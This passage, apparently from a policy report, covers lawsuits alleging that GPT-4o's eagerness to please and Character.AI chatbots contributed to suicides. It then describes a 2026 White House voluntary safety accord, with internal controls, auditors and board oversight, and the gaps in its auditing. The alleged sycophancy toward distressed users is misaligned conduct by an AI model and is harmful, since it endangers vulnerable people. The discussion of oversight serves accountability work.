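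Seven more suits followed in California that November, four over deaths by suicide and three over serious psychological harm. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously eager to please. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and again defended itself by citing its training, which it said taught ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

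States have begun to sue chatbot companies too. In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, alleging among other things that it had broken the state's consumer protection law. The same month, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several suits by families, including one over the death of a 14-year-old in Florida. A settlement usually ends a suit without a ruling on whether the company's assurances were true.

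Lawsuits can uncover information that auditors can't get. A court can order a developer to hand over test results, internal warnings and messages between staff. But lawsuits start after someone has been hurt and take years, and the documents often stay confidential.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Like the commitments of 2023, the accord is voluntary.

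Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to stop models from getting into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
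3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company responds.

The companies later agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by then. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

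The auditors appear to be responsible for checking internal controls, not public statements. Under the accord, they assess whether the controls work. In December the White House described their job more broadly, saying that each company would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Neither description includes checking launch posts, system cards or testimony. An auditor could therefore approve a company's controls without looking at the refusal rate it advertises.

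The two jobs overlap because an auditor who examines a company's monitoring may find evidence that a published figure is wrong, and would presumably report it to the board committee. It is less clear whether customers or legislators would hear about it, because the published summaries of the accord describe reports to the board but don't mention publication. Anthropic has gone further by saying that METR will publish its results.

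The accord also leaves open who can be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that it doesn't define auditors' qualifications, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep the promise by hiring either a firm that had helped design the controls under review or one with no ties to the company and full access. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules would probably bring her business, but the AI Evaluator Forum's signatories had raised much the same worries eleven days before the accord.

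Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Until then, no regulator can fine a company merely for missing one of the deadlines.

The FTC could act against a company that falsely told customers it had complied, even if compliance was voluntary. It has previously acted against businesses that claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for protecting Europeans' personal data, when they had let their certification lapse or had never obtained it.
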